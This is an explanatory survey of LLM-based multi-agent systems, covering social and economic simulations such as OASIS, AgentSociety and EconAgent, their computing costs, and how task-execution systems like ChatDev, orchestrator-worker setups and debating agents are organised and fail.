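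Nobody can read everything that a million users write, so OASIS also needs a recommendation system to choose what each agent sees. On its version of X, posts from followed accounts compete on likes. Posts from strangers get the score R × F × S:

R = ln((271.8 − age of post) / 100)  
F = max(1, log₁₀₀₀(author's followers + 1))  
S = cosine similarity between the post and the user's profile and recent posts

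R is 1 for a new post and falls to 0 when the post is 171.8 units of simulated time old. F is 1 for authors with fewer than 1,000 followers and reaches 2 at a million. A post from an author with a million followers can therefore rank level with an equally new post that is twice as similar to the reader's interests but comes from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers.

The Reddit version uses a different formula, based on the one that Reddit has published:

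h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Because 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net upvotes to rank equally with one that was posted 12.5 hours later.

These formulas are part of the simulation's assumptions about society. When Yang and colleagues switched off the recommendation system in their simulation of X, most posts stopped spreading early, typically after one popular user broadcast them. The exceptions were posts on some entertainment topics, whose fans already followed each other closely.

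The remaining problem is computing all the agents' decisions. In OASIS, agents send their requests to a queue without waiting for each other, and a manager spreads the requests evenly over the graphics processors (GPUs). On four Nvidia A100 GPUs, one step of a Reddit experiment took 0.33 minutes with 100 agents, 0.83 minutes with 1,000 and 15 minutes with 10,000. The last tenfold increase in agents made each step take 18 times as long. The million-user run used 24 of these GPUs for up to a week.

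### Serving large simulations in 2026

Two systems from 2026 reduce this time by managing GPU memory better. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token in GPU memory, in what is called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. A simulation with hundreds of agents can quickly fill this memory.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleSim*, start from the fact that most agents are idle at any moment, because walking home or sleeping needs no language model. Their system estimates how soon each agent will need the model again, a quantity they call invocation distance:

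D = min(D_action, D_interaction)

Suppose John's walk will last another 20 minutes, but Eddy is 60 metres away and approaching at one metre per second. They will meet in one minute and may talk, so John's D is one minute. ScaleSim keeps John's data on the GPU, or loads them before he needs them, and moves the data of agents with a larger D off the GPU. In tests with up to 1,000 agents, it ran up to 1.74 times as fast as the standard serving software SGLang. With meetings like those in Smallville, it was at most 1.31 times as fast, perhaps because chance encounters are harder to predict.

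Agents active at the same time often read much of the same text. In many simulations, a scheduler collects what every agent has just said and sends it all to every agent, so their caches contain almost the same results. In *TokenDance*, Bian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this in an eight-agent round of Generative Agents and found that any two caches were 91% to 97% alike. Their system stores one full cache and, for the other agents, only the differences from it. It could run up to 2.7 times as many agents at once as vLLM, another common serving program, within the same limit on response time.

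Both systems still run every agent. Researchers can save more by having some agents answer for others, though this changes the simulation itself. *Topology-Aware LLM-Driven Social Simulation* (2026) groups similar agents and asks the language model only about representatives. This used 43.0% to 93.4% fewer tokens than running every agent, and overall trends stayed close to those of the full runs.

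*APS* (2026) includes a more extreme method in its comparisons. Researchers first run a million agents in full, which takes 8.0 million model calls, and train a small classifier to predict what the language model would have answered. The classifier can then simulate ten million agents without further calls to the language model. However, it always picks the most probable outcome, so an agent with a 40% chance of changing its mind would never change it. A new topic, population or prompt format generally requires collecting new answers and retraining the classifier.

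### What one run costs

Take a modest simulation with 1,000 agents and 100 steps. Suppose every agent calls the model twice a step, once to decide and once to update its memory, and each call uses 2,000 tokens, counting both the prompt and the reply:

1,000 × 100 × 2 × 2,000 = 400 million tokens

At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, one run costs $400. One run is rarely enough, because the agents' choices vary from run to run. A study comparing two conditions with 20 runs each would need 16 billion tokens and cost $16,000. In 2023, Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars to run 25 agents for two days.

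The design choices described above change this figure a great deal. If only a tenth of the agents act at each step, the run needs 40 million tokens. Suppose instead that there is no selective retrieval, so every prompt includes the agent's whole history, and that each step adds 100 tokens to that history. The average call then grows from 2,000 to about 7,000 tokens, and the run needs about 1.4 billion. For the million-user run of OASIS, one 2,000-token call for every agent at every step would have used 120 billion tokens. With the activation probabilities that Yang and colleagues used, calls of the same size would use about 1.2 billion.

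Token use can also be uneven within a run. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) reports a simulated fire with one to five agents. With three or more agents, token use jumped at two particular steps, probably because several agents had to make new plans at once. Researchers simulating a disaster would want every agent to react, so they can't always reduce token use by activating fewer agents.

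With a fixed token budget, simulating more agents means running fewer repetitions. The 400 million tokens used in one run with 1,000 agents would also cover ten runs with 100, which would show how much the result varies by chance. But runs with few agents can miss effects. When Yang and colleagues posted false statements on their simulated Reddit, an initial dislike led to clearly more disagreement in the comments among 10,000 agents but made no visible difference to how 100 agents responded.

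## Three simulations examined: a society, an economy and a psychology experiment

Researchers usually run a simulation to explain how something happens, to forecast events, or to test what an intervention would do. Each purpose requires different evidence. Researchers can check a forecast against later events, but an explanation can fit every known fact and still be wrong.

### AgentSociety: gun control and a hurricane

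*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a city in which agents travel, work, shop and message each other. Each agent represents a resident and has a fairly stable profile (age, education, personality) and a changing state (emotions, needs, money, relationships). The agent's current need guides what it does next. In one example from the paper, an office worker gets hungry at 12:30, stops at a grocery store, compares prices and makes lunch.

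Piao and colleagues have run 10,000 such agents in their software, with about 5 million interactions. Each agent has roughly 492 interactions a day, of which 466 are look-ups of information about the city and only 9 are messages to other agents. The 10,000-agent run was a test of the software's speed. The social experiments for which they report a number of agents used 1,000 or fewer.

One experiment tested how contact with allies and opponents changes opinions on gun control by varying the messages that agents received. A control group only discussed the subject, after which 39% of agents held more extreme opinions and 33% held more moderate ones. A second group received persuasive messages only from their own side, and 52% became more extreme. A third group received them only from the other side, and 89% became more moderate while the other 11% changed sides.

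No agent in the third group ignored the messages or stubbornly held its position, which is implausible for people arguing about guns. The cause may be the same agreeableness that Isabella showed in Smallville.

The 52% is also less certain than it looks. The control group received no persuasive messages, so it differs from the second group in both the amount and the direction of persuasion. Piao and colleagues also don't say how many agents took part. With 100 independent agents in each group, the gap between 39% and 52% would be just under two standard errors, which chance could produce, but with 1,000 it would be nearly six.

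Another experiment can be compared with real events. Its 1,000 agents represented residents of Columbia, South Carolina, during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The researchers fed them weather updates and measured how many travelled. Before the storm, 70% to 90% of the agents in each district travelled. The share fell to about 30% when the hurricane arrived and then recovered.

Simulated daily trips followed much the same course as real mobility data from the company SafeGraph. Piao and colleagues rescaled both curves, so they can be compared on the timing and shape of the drop but not on the number of trips. The curves differed most around the storm's peak, when emergency planners would most need the simulation to be accurate. A single rule that keeps agents at home during a storm warning would also produce a drop and a recovery, so a comparison with such a rule would have been useful.

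The gun-control experiment is a test of an intervention, while the hurricane experiment is a forecast made after the event.

### Six changes to a social platform

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) examines whether better design could resolve three common complaints about social media: that people mostly follow their own side, that a few users get nearly all the attention, and that extreme users get more of it than moderate ones. The simulation's 500 agents represent Americans who answered a national election survey, which supplied their age, income, religion, party and other traits.

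At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user can write about a news headline, repost something or follow somebody. The user sees ten posts, five from followed accounts and five popular ones from strangers. Larooij and Törnberg ran every version of the platform five times on GPT-4o-mini. They measured one-sided following with the E–I index:

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

Here E is the number of follows between political groups and I is the number within them. The unchanged platform averaged −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a group. Attention was also very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

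The third complaint barely appeared. The correlation between a user's extremity and number of followers was 0.11, so extremity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower counts. In one of the five runs, the correlation was 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, each in a more drastic form than a company would be likely to accept:

| Change | Followers of the most popular user | Main effect |
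|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' newest posts, not their most popular | 56 | Attention much more equal, but extreme users gain influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Almost none |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | More follows across party lines, less advantage for extreme users, attention slightly less equal |
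| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Almost none |

Favouring empathy and reasoning produced the most cross-party contact, but the E–I index only reached −0.74, meaning about 87% of follows stayed within a group.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that these problems persist because of how reposts build the network. A repost shows a post to people who don't follow its author, and some of them then become followers. Users mostly repost what provokes them or suits their party. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems can arise without any recommendation algorithm.

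Larooij and Törnberg's explanation is too sweeping when applied to unequal attention. The unchanged platform recommended popular posts by strangers, and when they replaced these with the newest ones, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Their explanation is better supported for one-sided following, which persisted after every change. It persisted even when biographies were removed, perhaps because the posts themselves revealed users' party.

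The results from Larooij and Törnberg's platform and AgentSociety also seem to conflict on the effect of opponents' messages. These messages shifted every agent's opinion in AgentSociety's gun-control experiment but changed almost nothing on the platform. Both results could be right, because AgentSociety measured opinions while the platform measured follows and reposts. However, Larooij and Törnberg cite a 2018 study of real users by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, and this did not happen in AgentSociety's third group.

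An earlier simulation that Törnberg also worked on had more hopeful results. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023) compared three news feeds and found the most constructive conversation across party lines in the feed that highlighted posts liked by people with opposing views. This doesn't contradict the later result, since people can be polite to opponents they would never follow.

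Larooij and Törnberg regard their results as upper limits on what each change could achieve, because they tested drastic versions. The limits hold only if people would react as the agents did. For instance, no agent could leave the platform out of boredom, although real users tend to be less active when feeds show the newest posts first. The researchers wanted to find an explanation as well as test interventions, and they call the findings a starting point for further inquiry.

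### EconAgent: from one household's month to inflation

AgentSociety's city also has an economy. When Piao and colleagues gave every agent $1,000 a month, spending rose and scores on a depression questionnaire fell, as in a real trial in Texas. Some of the same researchers had already built a simulation focused on the economy.

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether households run by a language model produce realistic inflation and unemployment. Its 100 agents, all running on GPT-3.5, represent American workers aged 18 to 60, with ages and wages modelled on US data for 2018. Each step is one month, and the main analysis covers 240 months.

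One agent is Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete who can earn $84,145 this month and has $12,456 in savings. His prompt gives these figures along with prices, taxes and the interest rate. The month then goes as follows:

1. The model returns two numbers between 0 and 1, Adam's willingness to work and the share of his money that he wants to spend. Suppose they are 0.9 and 0.2. The program has him work with a probability of 90%.
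2. If he works, he produces 168 units of goods, one per hour, and receives his wage. He pays $28,216 in tax, and the government divides all tax revenue equally among the agents. If his share is $6,351, he now has $74,736.
3. He wants to spend 20% of this, or $14,947, which would buy 110 units at the current price of $135.82. The program adds up the demand of all agents, D, and compares it with the stock of goods, G:

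   φ = (D − G) / max(D, G)

4. Prices and wages rise if φ is positive and fall if it is negative. The price changes by a random percentage of up to 10% × |φ|, and each wage by up to 5% × |φ|. If agents want 18,000 units and only 15,000 exist, φ is 0.167, so the price rises by at most 1.67% and wages by at most 0.83%.
5. The agents shop in random order, and those who come late may find the goods sold out.

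Once a year, a bank sets the interest rate r on savings from inflation π and unemployment u:

r = max(0.03 + 0.5 × (π − 0.02) + 0.5 × (0.04 − u), 0)

Inflation is the change in the average price since the previous year, and unemployment is the share of months in which agents did not work. With inflation at 4% and unemployment at 8%, the rate is 2%.

For comparison, Li and colleagues put other decision-makers into the same economy. Some followed rules that economists had published in 2011 and 2013. One set bases spending on income and past savings, the other only on current income. A further version mixed the two. The last kind, from a project called the AI Economist, had been trained with reinforcement learning to maximise its own benefit.

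From the fourth year on, inflation in the simulation with language-model households stayed between −5% and 5%, while in the other versions it sometimes exceeded 20%. Unemployment was mostly between 2% and 12%, compared with about 46% for the AI Economist's agents. The comparison slightly disadvantages the rule-based households, because their rules were designed for more complex economies, where Li and colleagues acknowledge that they partly reproduce the expected patterns.

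### What the Phillips curve and Okun's law can show

Li and colleagues also checked two regularities that economists often use to judge such models. According to the Phillips curve, wages grow more slowly in years of high unemployment, and according to Okun's law, output grows more slowly when unemployment rises. EconAgent reproduced both, with correlations of −0.619 for the Phillips curve and −0.918 for Okun's law (−1 is a perfect negative correlation).

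The weaker correlation is better evidence about the language model. In this economy, each agent who works produces exactly 168 units a month, and real output is the number of units multiplied by a fixed price. Output must therefore fall in any year when unemployment rises, however the agents make their decisions. The match with Okun's law comes from these equations and provides almost no evidence about the language model.

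By contrast, the equations alone tend to produce the opposite of the Phillips curve. When fewer agents work, they make fewer goods, the shortage grows and wages rise. The rule-based agents showed this wrong pattern. Wages can fall only if households cut their spending by more than production drops. EconAgent's households did become more cautious, and wanted to spend a significantly smaller share of their money in the year of highest unemployment than in the year of lowest.

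This caution may come from textbooks. The prompts mention unemployment, inflation and deflation by name, and GPT-3.5 was trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to them. That is not a problem if households respond this way, but Li and colleagues did not compare their agents' individual decisions with those of real households.

Unemployment in this simulation also means choosing not to work. There are no firms, so nobody can lose a job, and agents who did not work last month always receive a new offer. When Li and colleagues added a sentence about the COVID-19 national emergency to all prompts after March 2020, unemployment surged, as it did in the United States, though not by the same amount. The simulated workers had decided to stay at home, whereas many real workers lost their jobs when businesses closed. A government that relied on this simulation might try to persuade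 people to return to work when it should be helping employers.

Li and colleagues use EconAgent to try to explain how household decisions add up to familiar economic patterns. They say it can't yet produce accurate forecasts or be used to choose better policies.

### Matching students to schools

Some markets have no prices. Schools, for example, usually choose among applicants without selling places to the highest bidder. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) examines how LLM agents would fare in such markets if people delegated their decisions to the agents. Five agents acted for students and five for schools, each with given preferences. In other versions, the agents acted for job seekers and companies, or for parents and nurseries.

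The researchers let agents negotiate matches freely in some markets and used a fixed procedure in others. The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance. Each student applies to their first-choice school, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected students then apply to the next school on their lists, and this continues until there are no new rejections.

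Because acceptances are provisional, students don't hurt their chances at other schools by first applying to one that is out of reach, so ranking schools honestly is always best. Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final immediately. A student who is rejected by their first choice may find their second choice already full, so ranking schools dishonestly can get a student into a better school.

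One measure of success was whether the match was stable, meaning that nobody would rather be unmatched and no student and school would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86 of 100 trials in every setting. Free negotiation produced one in at most 60 when the program chose who talked to whom. It did better when applicants could choose whom to approach, and in a few settings it nearly always produced a stable match.

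Hoshino and colleagues also measured how often agents submitted honest lists. Under deferred acceptance, agents did so 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance can give applicants better places, but they can occasionally gain by submitting dishonest lists. The agents' rate of honesty fell to 87% under this variant, as rational choice theory would suggest, while the rate for people rose to about 70%.

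The models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had probably been trained on texts about that theory, since their reasoning sometimes named the procedure and its best strategy when the prompts mentioned neither. But their choices were not perfectly rational. Across all the procedures, 62% of lists were honest in the school version and 58% in the job version, although the rules were identical.

This simulation tested an intervention, the introduction of a matching procedure, in a market of agents that act for people. A city forecasting how its own families would fill in their forms would have to treat the 95% figure as an error.

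### The Turing Experiments

Excessive competence was already a problem in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022), which used now outdated models to study which kinds of human behaviour a language model can reproduce. In its tests, called Turing Experiments, a model has to reproduce the answers of a whole group of participants, including the differences between them, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's imitation game.

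They began with the ultimatum game. One player receives $10 and offers part of it to another, who can accept or reject it. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often turn down offers they find unfair.

Aher and colleagues gave the simulated participants little more than names. A prompt would describe Mr. Wagner offering Ms. Huang $4 and end at the point where she decides, and the program recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "accept" and "reject". The researchers varied the offer from $0 to $10 and used 10,000 pairs of names, with surnames common in five racial groups.

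The largest of the five models in this test responded much like people. It almost always accepted offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, while the smaller models' decisions depended little on the amount. In the largest model's simulations, men accepted $2 from women 60% of the time, and women accepted $2 from men 20% of the time. Studies of people have also found differences between men and women, but not consistently, so the model may have exaggerated a stereotype.

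Another experiment concerned the wisdom of crowds, the observation that the median of many guesses is often more accurate than most of the individual guesses. In 1907, Francis Galton examined 787 guesses of an ox's weight. The median was off by 9 pounds, less than 1%, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants ten general-knowledge questions, including the melting point of aluminium. With ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer was exactly right and the middle half of the answers didn't vary at all. For aluminium, most participants apparently answered 660°C, the correct figure. These simulated crowds are useless for studying the wisdom of crowds because they have no individual errors to cancel out.

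Aher and colleagues named the problem "hyper-accuracy distortion". For example, when they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how far away the moon is, the child worked out that the drive would take 3,982 hours. Since earlier models didn't seem to have the problem, they suspected that training for truthfulness was the cause. Although this training makes a model a better assistant, it also makes the model less suitable for simulating the public.

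More recent evidence comes from tasks other than the general-knowledge quiz. In the study by Hoshino and colleagues, models from 2025 still gave honest lists, the best strategy, more often than people do. They also cite work by Kitadai and colleagues in which language models behaved much like the rational individuals of economic theory. A repeat of the quiz with current models would need to test whether a persona can make a model answer like somebody who doesn't know the melting point of aluminium, even though the model does.

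### A sample is not a system

The participants in the ultimatum game and the quiz never interacted, so they are a sample of separate individuals. Ms. Huang's answer did not enter anyone else's prompt, and the program, not another agent, set Mr. Wagner's offer to her. Aher and colleagues could have run the 10,000 pairs in any order and expected the same distribution of answers.

In an interacting system, the order in which agents act matters because one agent's action changes what the next agent faces. EconAgent's households never exchange messages, but they still form such a system because one household can buy the last of the goods and leave none for the next, and their combined demand changes the price for everyone.

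Adding agents to a sample gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, but it doesn't bring that tendency closer to what people would answer. In a system where agents interact, more agents can change the result itself, as happened with the disliked posts on OASIS's simulated Reddit.

Mou and colleagues call a model's ability to reproduce the responses of particular people "algorithmic fidelity". A sample needs only algorithmic fidelity, but a system also needs agents that influence each other realistically. Five of the quiz questions came from a 2013 study by Moussaïd and colleagues on how social influence shapes opinions. To simulate that influence, Aher and colleagues would have had to show participants each other's guesses, which would have turned the sample into a system.

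They hoped to forecast how people would behave in an experiment that nobody has yet run. They think sufficiently faithful models could eventually help where an experiment would be dangerous, such as finding out what to say to someone who is suicidal. But the same danger would prevent researchers from running the experiment to check the forecast.

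## How a task-execution system is organised

Designers of a task-execution system can choose whichever communication structure works, because the agents don't need to influence one another as people would. The main options are a layered pipeline, a centralised system in which an orchestrator divides the task among workers and combines their results, a decentralised debate, and a hybrid of these. The structure determines what each agent can read and which agents could notice a mistake.

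### Pipelines: ChatDev and MetaGPT

The best-known early pipelines imitate a software company. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one that turns a short request, such as "develop a Gomoku game" (five in a row), into a program. Its three phases (design, coding and testing) come from the waterfall model, a traditional way of developing software one stage at a time. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven roles for its agents: chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester.

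Only two agents work on each subtask. An instructor tells an assistant what to do, and the assistant proposes a solution. Qian and colleagues write the result as

T = τ(C(I, A))

where C is the conversation between instructor I and assistant A, and τ extracts the solution they agree on. In the design phase, the chief executive and the chief technology officer might settle the features of the game. A programmer then writes the code, a reviewer reads it for faults such as endless loops, and a tester runs it.

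The next phase receives the solution without the conversation that produced it. This keeps prompts short, but the programmer may learn that a game needs an undo button without learning which alternatives the designers rejected. Within a subtask, the assistant can ask questions before answering. If the instructor wants a missing library added, for example, the assistant can ask for its exact name instead of guessing.

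*MetaGPT* (2023) builds its pipeline around standard operating procedures, the written steps that companies use for routine work. A product manager agent breaks down the request, an architect designs the system, engineers write its parts and a tester checks them. According to *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), these agents exchange structured documents instead of chatting freely.

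The documents go into a shared message pool, which *LLMs Working in Harmony* (2025) describes as a publish-subscribe mechanism. An engineer can therefore read the architect's design directly instead of relying on another agent's account of it. A fixed format also exposes some omissions, since an empty field is easier to notice than a topic that never came up in conversation, but it doesn't reveal whether the contents of a field are correct.

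Pipelines fail when a later stage relies too heavily on an earlier one's output. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that had to estimate a probability. The later stages didn't check whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the pipeline produced a confident figure.

A reviewer or tester should catch such errors, but only if it knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that an agent told only to check whether a result is good will approve almost anything. The measures that Qian and colleagues used to evaluate whole programs have a similar gap:

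| Measure | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: share of programs without unfinished placeholders | 0.560 | 0.483 |
| Executability: share that compile and run | 0.880 | 0.415 |
| Consistency: similarity in meaning between request and code | 0.802 | 0.760 |
| Quality: the three figures multiplied together | 0.395 | 0.152 |

ChatDev's quality score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's, mostly because its programs are more than twice as likely to run. The score doesn't measure whether a program follows the right rules, so a Gomoku program that awarded victory for four in a row instead of five could do well on every measure. Qian and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare the programs. People preferred ChatDev's in 88% of comparisons with MetaGPT's, whereas GPT-4 preferred them in only 57%.

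### An orchestrator with workers

A pipeline's stages exist before the request arrives. That suits software better than research, where each discovery can change what to look up next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a system whose lead agent decides on the division of work for each question:

1. The lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, the text that the model can take in at once. The window holds 200,000 tokens, and the plan could otherwise disappear when the system cuts older text.
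2. It creates workers, typically three to five at a time, each with a separate context. It gives every worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.
3. The workers search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines them and decides whether to create more workers.
4. Once the lead agent has enough, a citation agent receives the findings and the report and locates the source passages that support its claims.

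This arrangement, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, while the lead agent divided the companies among its workers and found the correct answers.

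Anthropic also reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives a range of three to ten times as many as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens go into repeating background information for several agents, coordinating them and summarising their results.

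Token use may explain much of the gain. On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find hard-to-locate information on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. It doesn't report how a single agent would have done on the internal test with the same number of tokens.

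Much depends on the lead agent's instructions. In early versions, when the lead agent asked workers to research "the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent also created as many as 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic's engineers added rules to the prompt that called for one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

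The checking of source quality was also weak. Human testers noticed that the agents preferred pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. The engineers then added advice on source quality. A citation agent can find a passage that supports a claim even when the source is unreliable.

### One question and three workers

Suppose a homeowner asks whether a heat pump would lower the heating bill of an old house with a gas boiler. The lead agent creates three workers. The token counts below are invented and include each token once, although the model processes an agent's history again at every step.

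| Agent | Tokens used | Tokens returned to the lead | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A: energy prices | 18,000 | 600 | Cheaper electricity at night |
| Worker B: heat pumps in field trials | 40,000 | 900 | Efficiency falls when radiators need hotter water |
| Worker C: alterations to old houses | 22,000 | 700 | Small old radiators need hotter water |
| Lead agent | 7,000 | | |
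| Citation agent | 13,000 | | |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **2,200** | |

Worker A reports that a unit of energy costs three times as much as electricity as it does as gas. Worker B reports that heat pumps produced an average of 3.6 units of heat per unit of electricity. The boiler turns 90% of the gas's energy into heat, so the lead agent calculates:

new bill ÷ old bill = 0.9 × 3 ÷ 3.6 = 0.75

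It gives the homeowner an estimated saving of 25%. But this house has small radiators, which need hotter water, and heat pumps that supplied hotter water in the trials had an efficiency of only 2.5. So the correct ratio is 0.9 × 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.08, an 8% increase.

Neither worker made an obvious mistake. B did not know about the radiators, so an average seemed adequate. C was listing alterations and had no reason to explain water temperature. The lead agent could have asked B for more detail, but it saw less than 3% of the 80,000 tokens the workers had used, and nothing in that part gave it a reason to ask. The citation agent then found the figure of 3.6 in the trial report, so the homeowner received the wrong answer with a correct citation.

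Summaries this short are not unusual. OCDevel, a podcast on software development, cites an Anthropic example in which a worker read about 6,100 tokens of files and returned 420, or about 7%. If a worker divides its task among workers of its own, each level shortens the results again. If two levels each keep 7%, about 0.5% reaches the top, so 100,000 tokens at the bottom become 490.

One remedy is for workers to save their full results in files and send the lead agent only a reference. Anthropic recommends this to avoid a "game of telephone", in which a message changes with each retelling. The lead agent could then have opened Worker B's table, but only if it had a reason to. Importing everything automatically would defeat the purpose of separate contexts. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes a case in which a request to check on some agents pulled one worker's complete transcript, tens of thousands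 of tokens long, into the main conversation.

Direct messages between workers might also have helped. In the 2025 system, workers could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent had to wait for a whole group to finish before it could redirect any of them. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (2026) suggests that newer models can handle direct messages and long-lived workers, both of which used to be too fragile.

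### Peers who debate

In a debate, every agent receives the question, sometimes along with evidence that others lack. The agents exchange answers and arguments, revise their views, and settle the matter by a vote or through a judge. They check each other, so the method works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time:

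0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If all three always make the same errors, voting leaves the figure at 70%.

Agents that share a model can make very similar choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Debate between agents would probably protect better against shared errors if the agents had different evidence or used different models.

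Giving agents different evidence helps only if they use it. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. After discussion, groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

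The single agent started with the facts already gathered, an advantage it may not have in practice. But gathering them could be a separate step, in which the program requires every agent to list the facts it has before any agent proposes an answer.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports one case in which peer criticism silenced an agent that held a correct minority view, and another in which agents seeking consensus drifted towards the midpoint of their estimates. Compromise is a poor result when one agent has the decisive evidence, though it is sensible when all the agents are equally well informed.

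A larger count suggests that agents neglect evidence more often than they misread it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 300 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) in which agents ignored a relevant result, left it out of the debate or failed to share it, and only 14 in which they misread one. In 715 traces, agents failed to find the evidence or connected it to the wrong part of the question. Further debate can't supply evidence that no agent has found.

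### Hybrids

A hybrid can use a different structure for each part of a task. Anthropic describes a common hybrid in which an orchestrator runs the overall task, but some workers write their findings to a shared store that the others can read. In the heat pump example, this would have let B see C's note about radiators while B was still reading the trial results.

Shared stores can also produce loops. One agent posts a finding, another responds, and the first replies again, which uses up tokens without making progress on the task. The program therefore needs a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a number of rounds without new findings.

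Anthropic searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws using 45 agents with equal roles and a central arbiter. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt. The agents coordinated on a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and the arbiter decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents that worked independently on assigned sections of code found 21 with 6.5 million.

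The group found roughly 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found 3.2. However, about half of the group's flaws were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, both methods needed similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage may therefore have come mainly from its freedom to search elsewhere. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so using both would have been worthwhile.

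Agents that write shared code have to rely on each other, unlike agents that hunt for bugs, which can work independently. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups were given only general advice to form teams, others were given prescribed roles, and others had a chief executive who assigned the work. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad.

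The choice of model mattered more. Teams of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), respectively, but few were merged into the game because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

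The chief executive's authority came from a prompt, which the other agents could follow badly, so these results don't show that structure is useless. In ChatDev, by contrast, ordinary code controls the order of work, so testing can't begin before the coding phase ends.

### The Cemri classification of failures

The best-known classification of these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied about 150 traces from existing systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and counted a run as a failure if it did not achieve the task's objectives. From the traces they derived 14 failure modes in three groups:

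| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
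| Verification of the task | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

To test the definitions, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, 15 traces are few for 14 modes, some of which are rare. The researchers then used a language model to label a larger set of traces.

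The labels describe what went wrong more reliably than why it went wrong. Workers B and C would probably be labelled as withholding information, though neither had any indication that its information mattered. The failure came mainly from how the lead agent divided the question. If a designer responded to the label by telling workers to share more, the summaries might get longer and still omit the relevant row.

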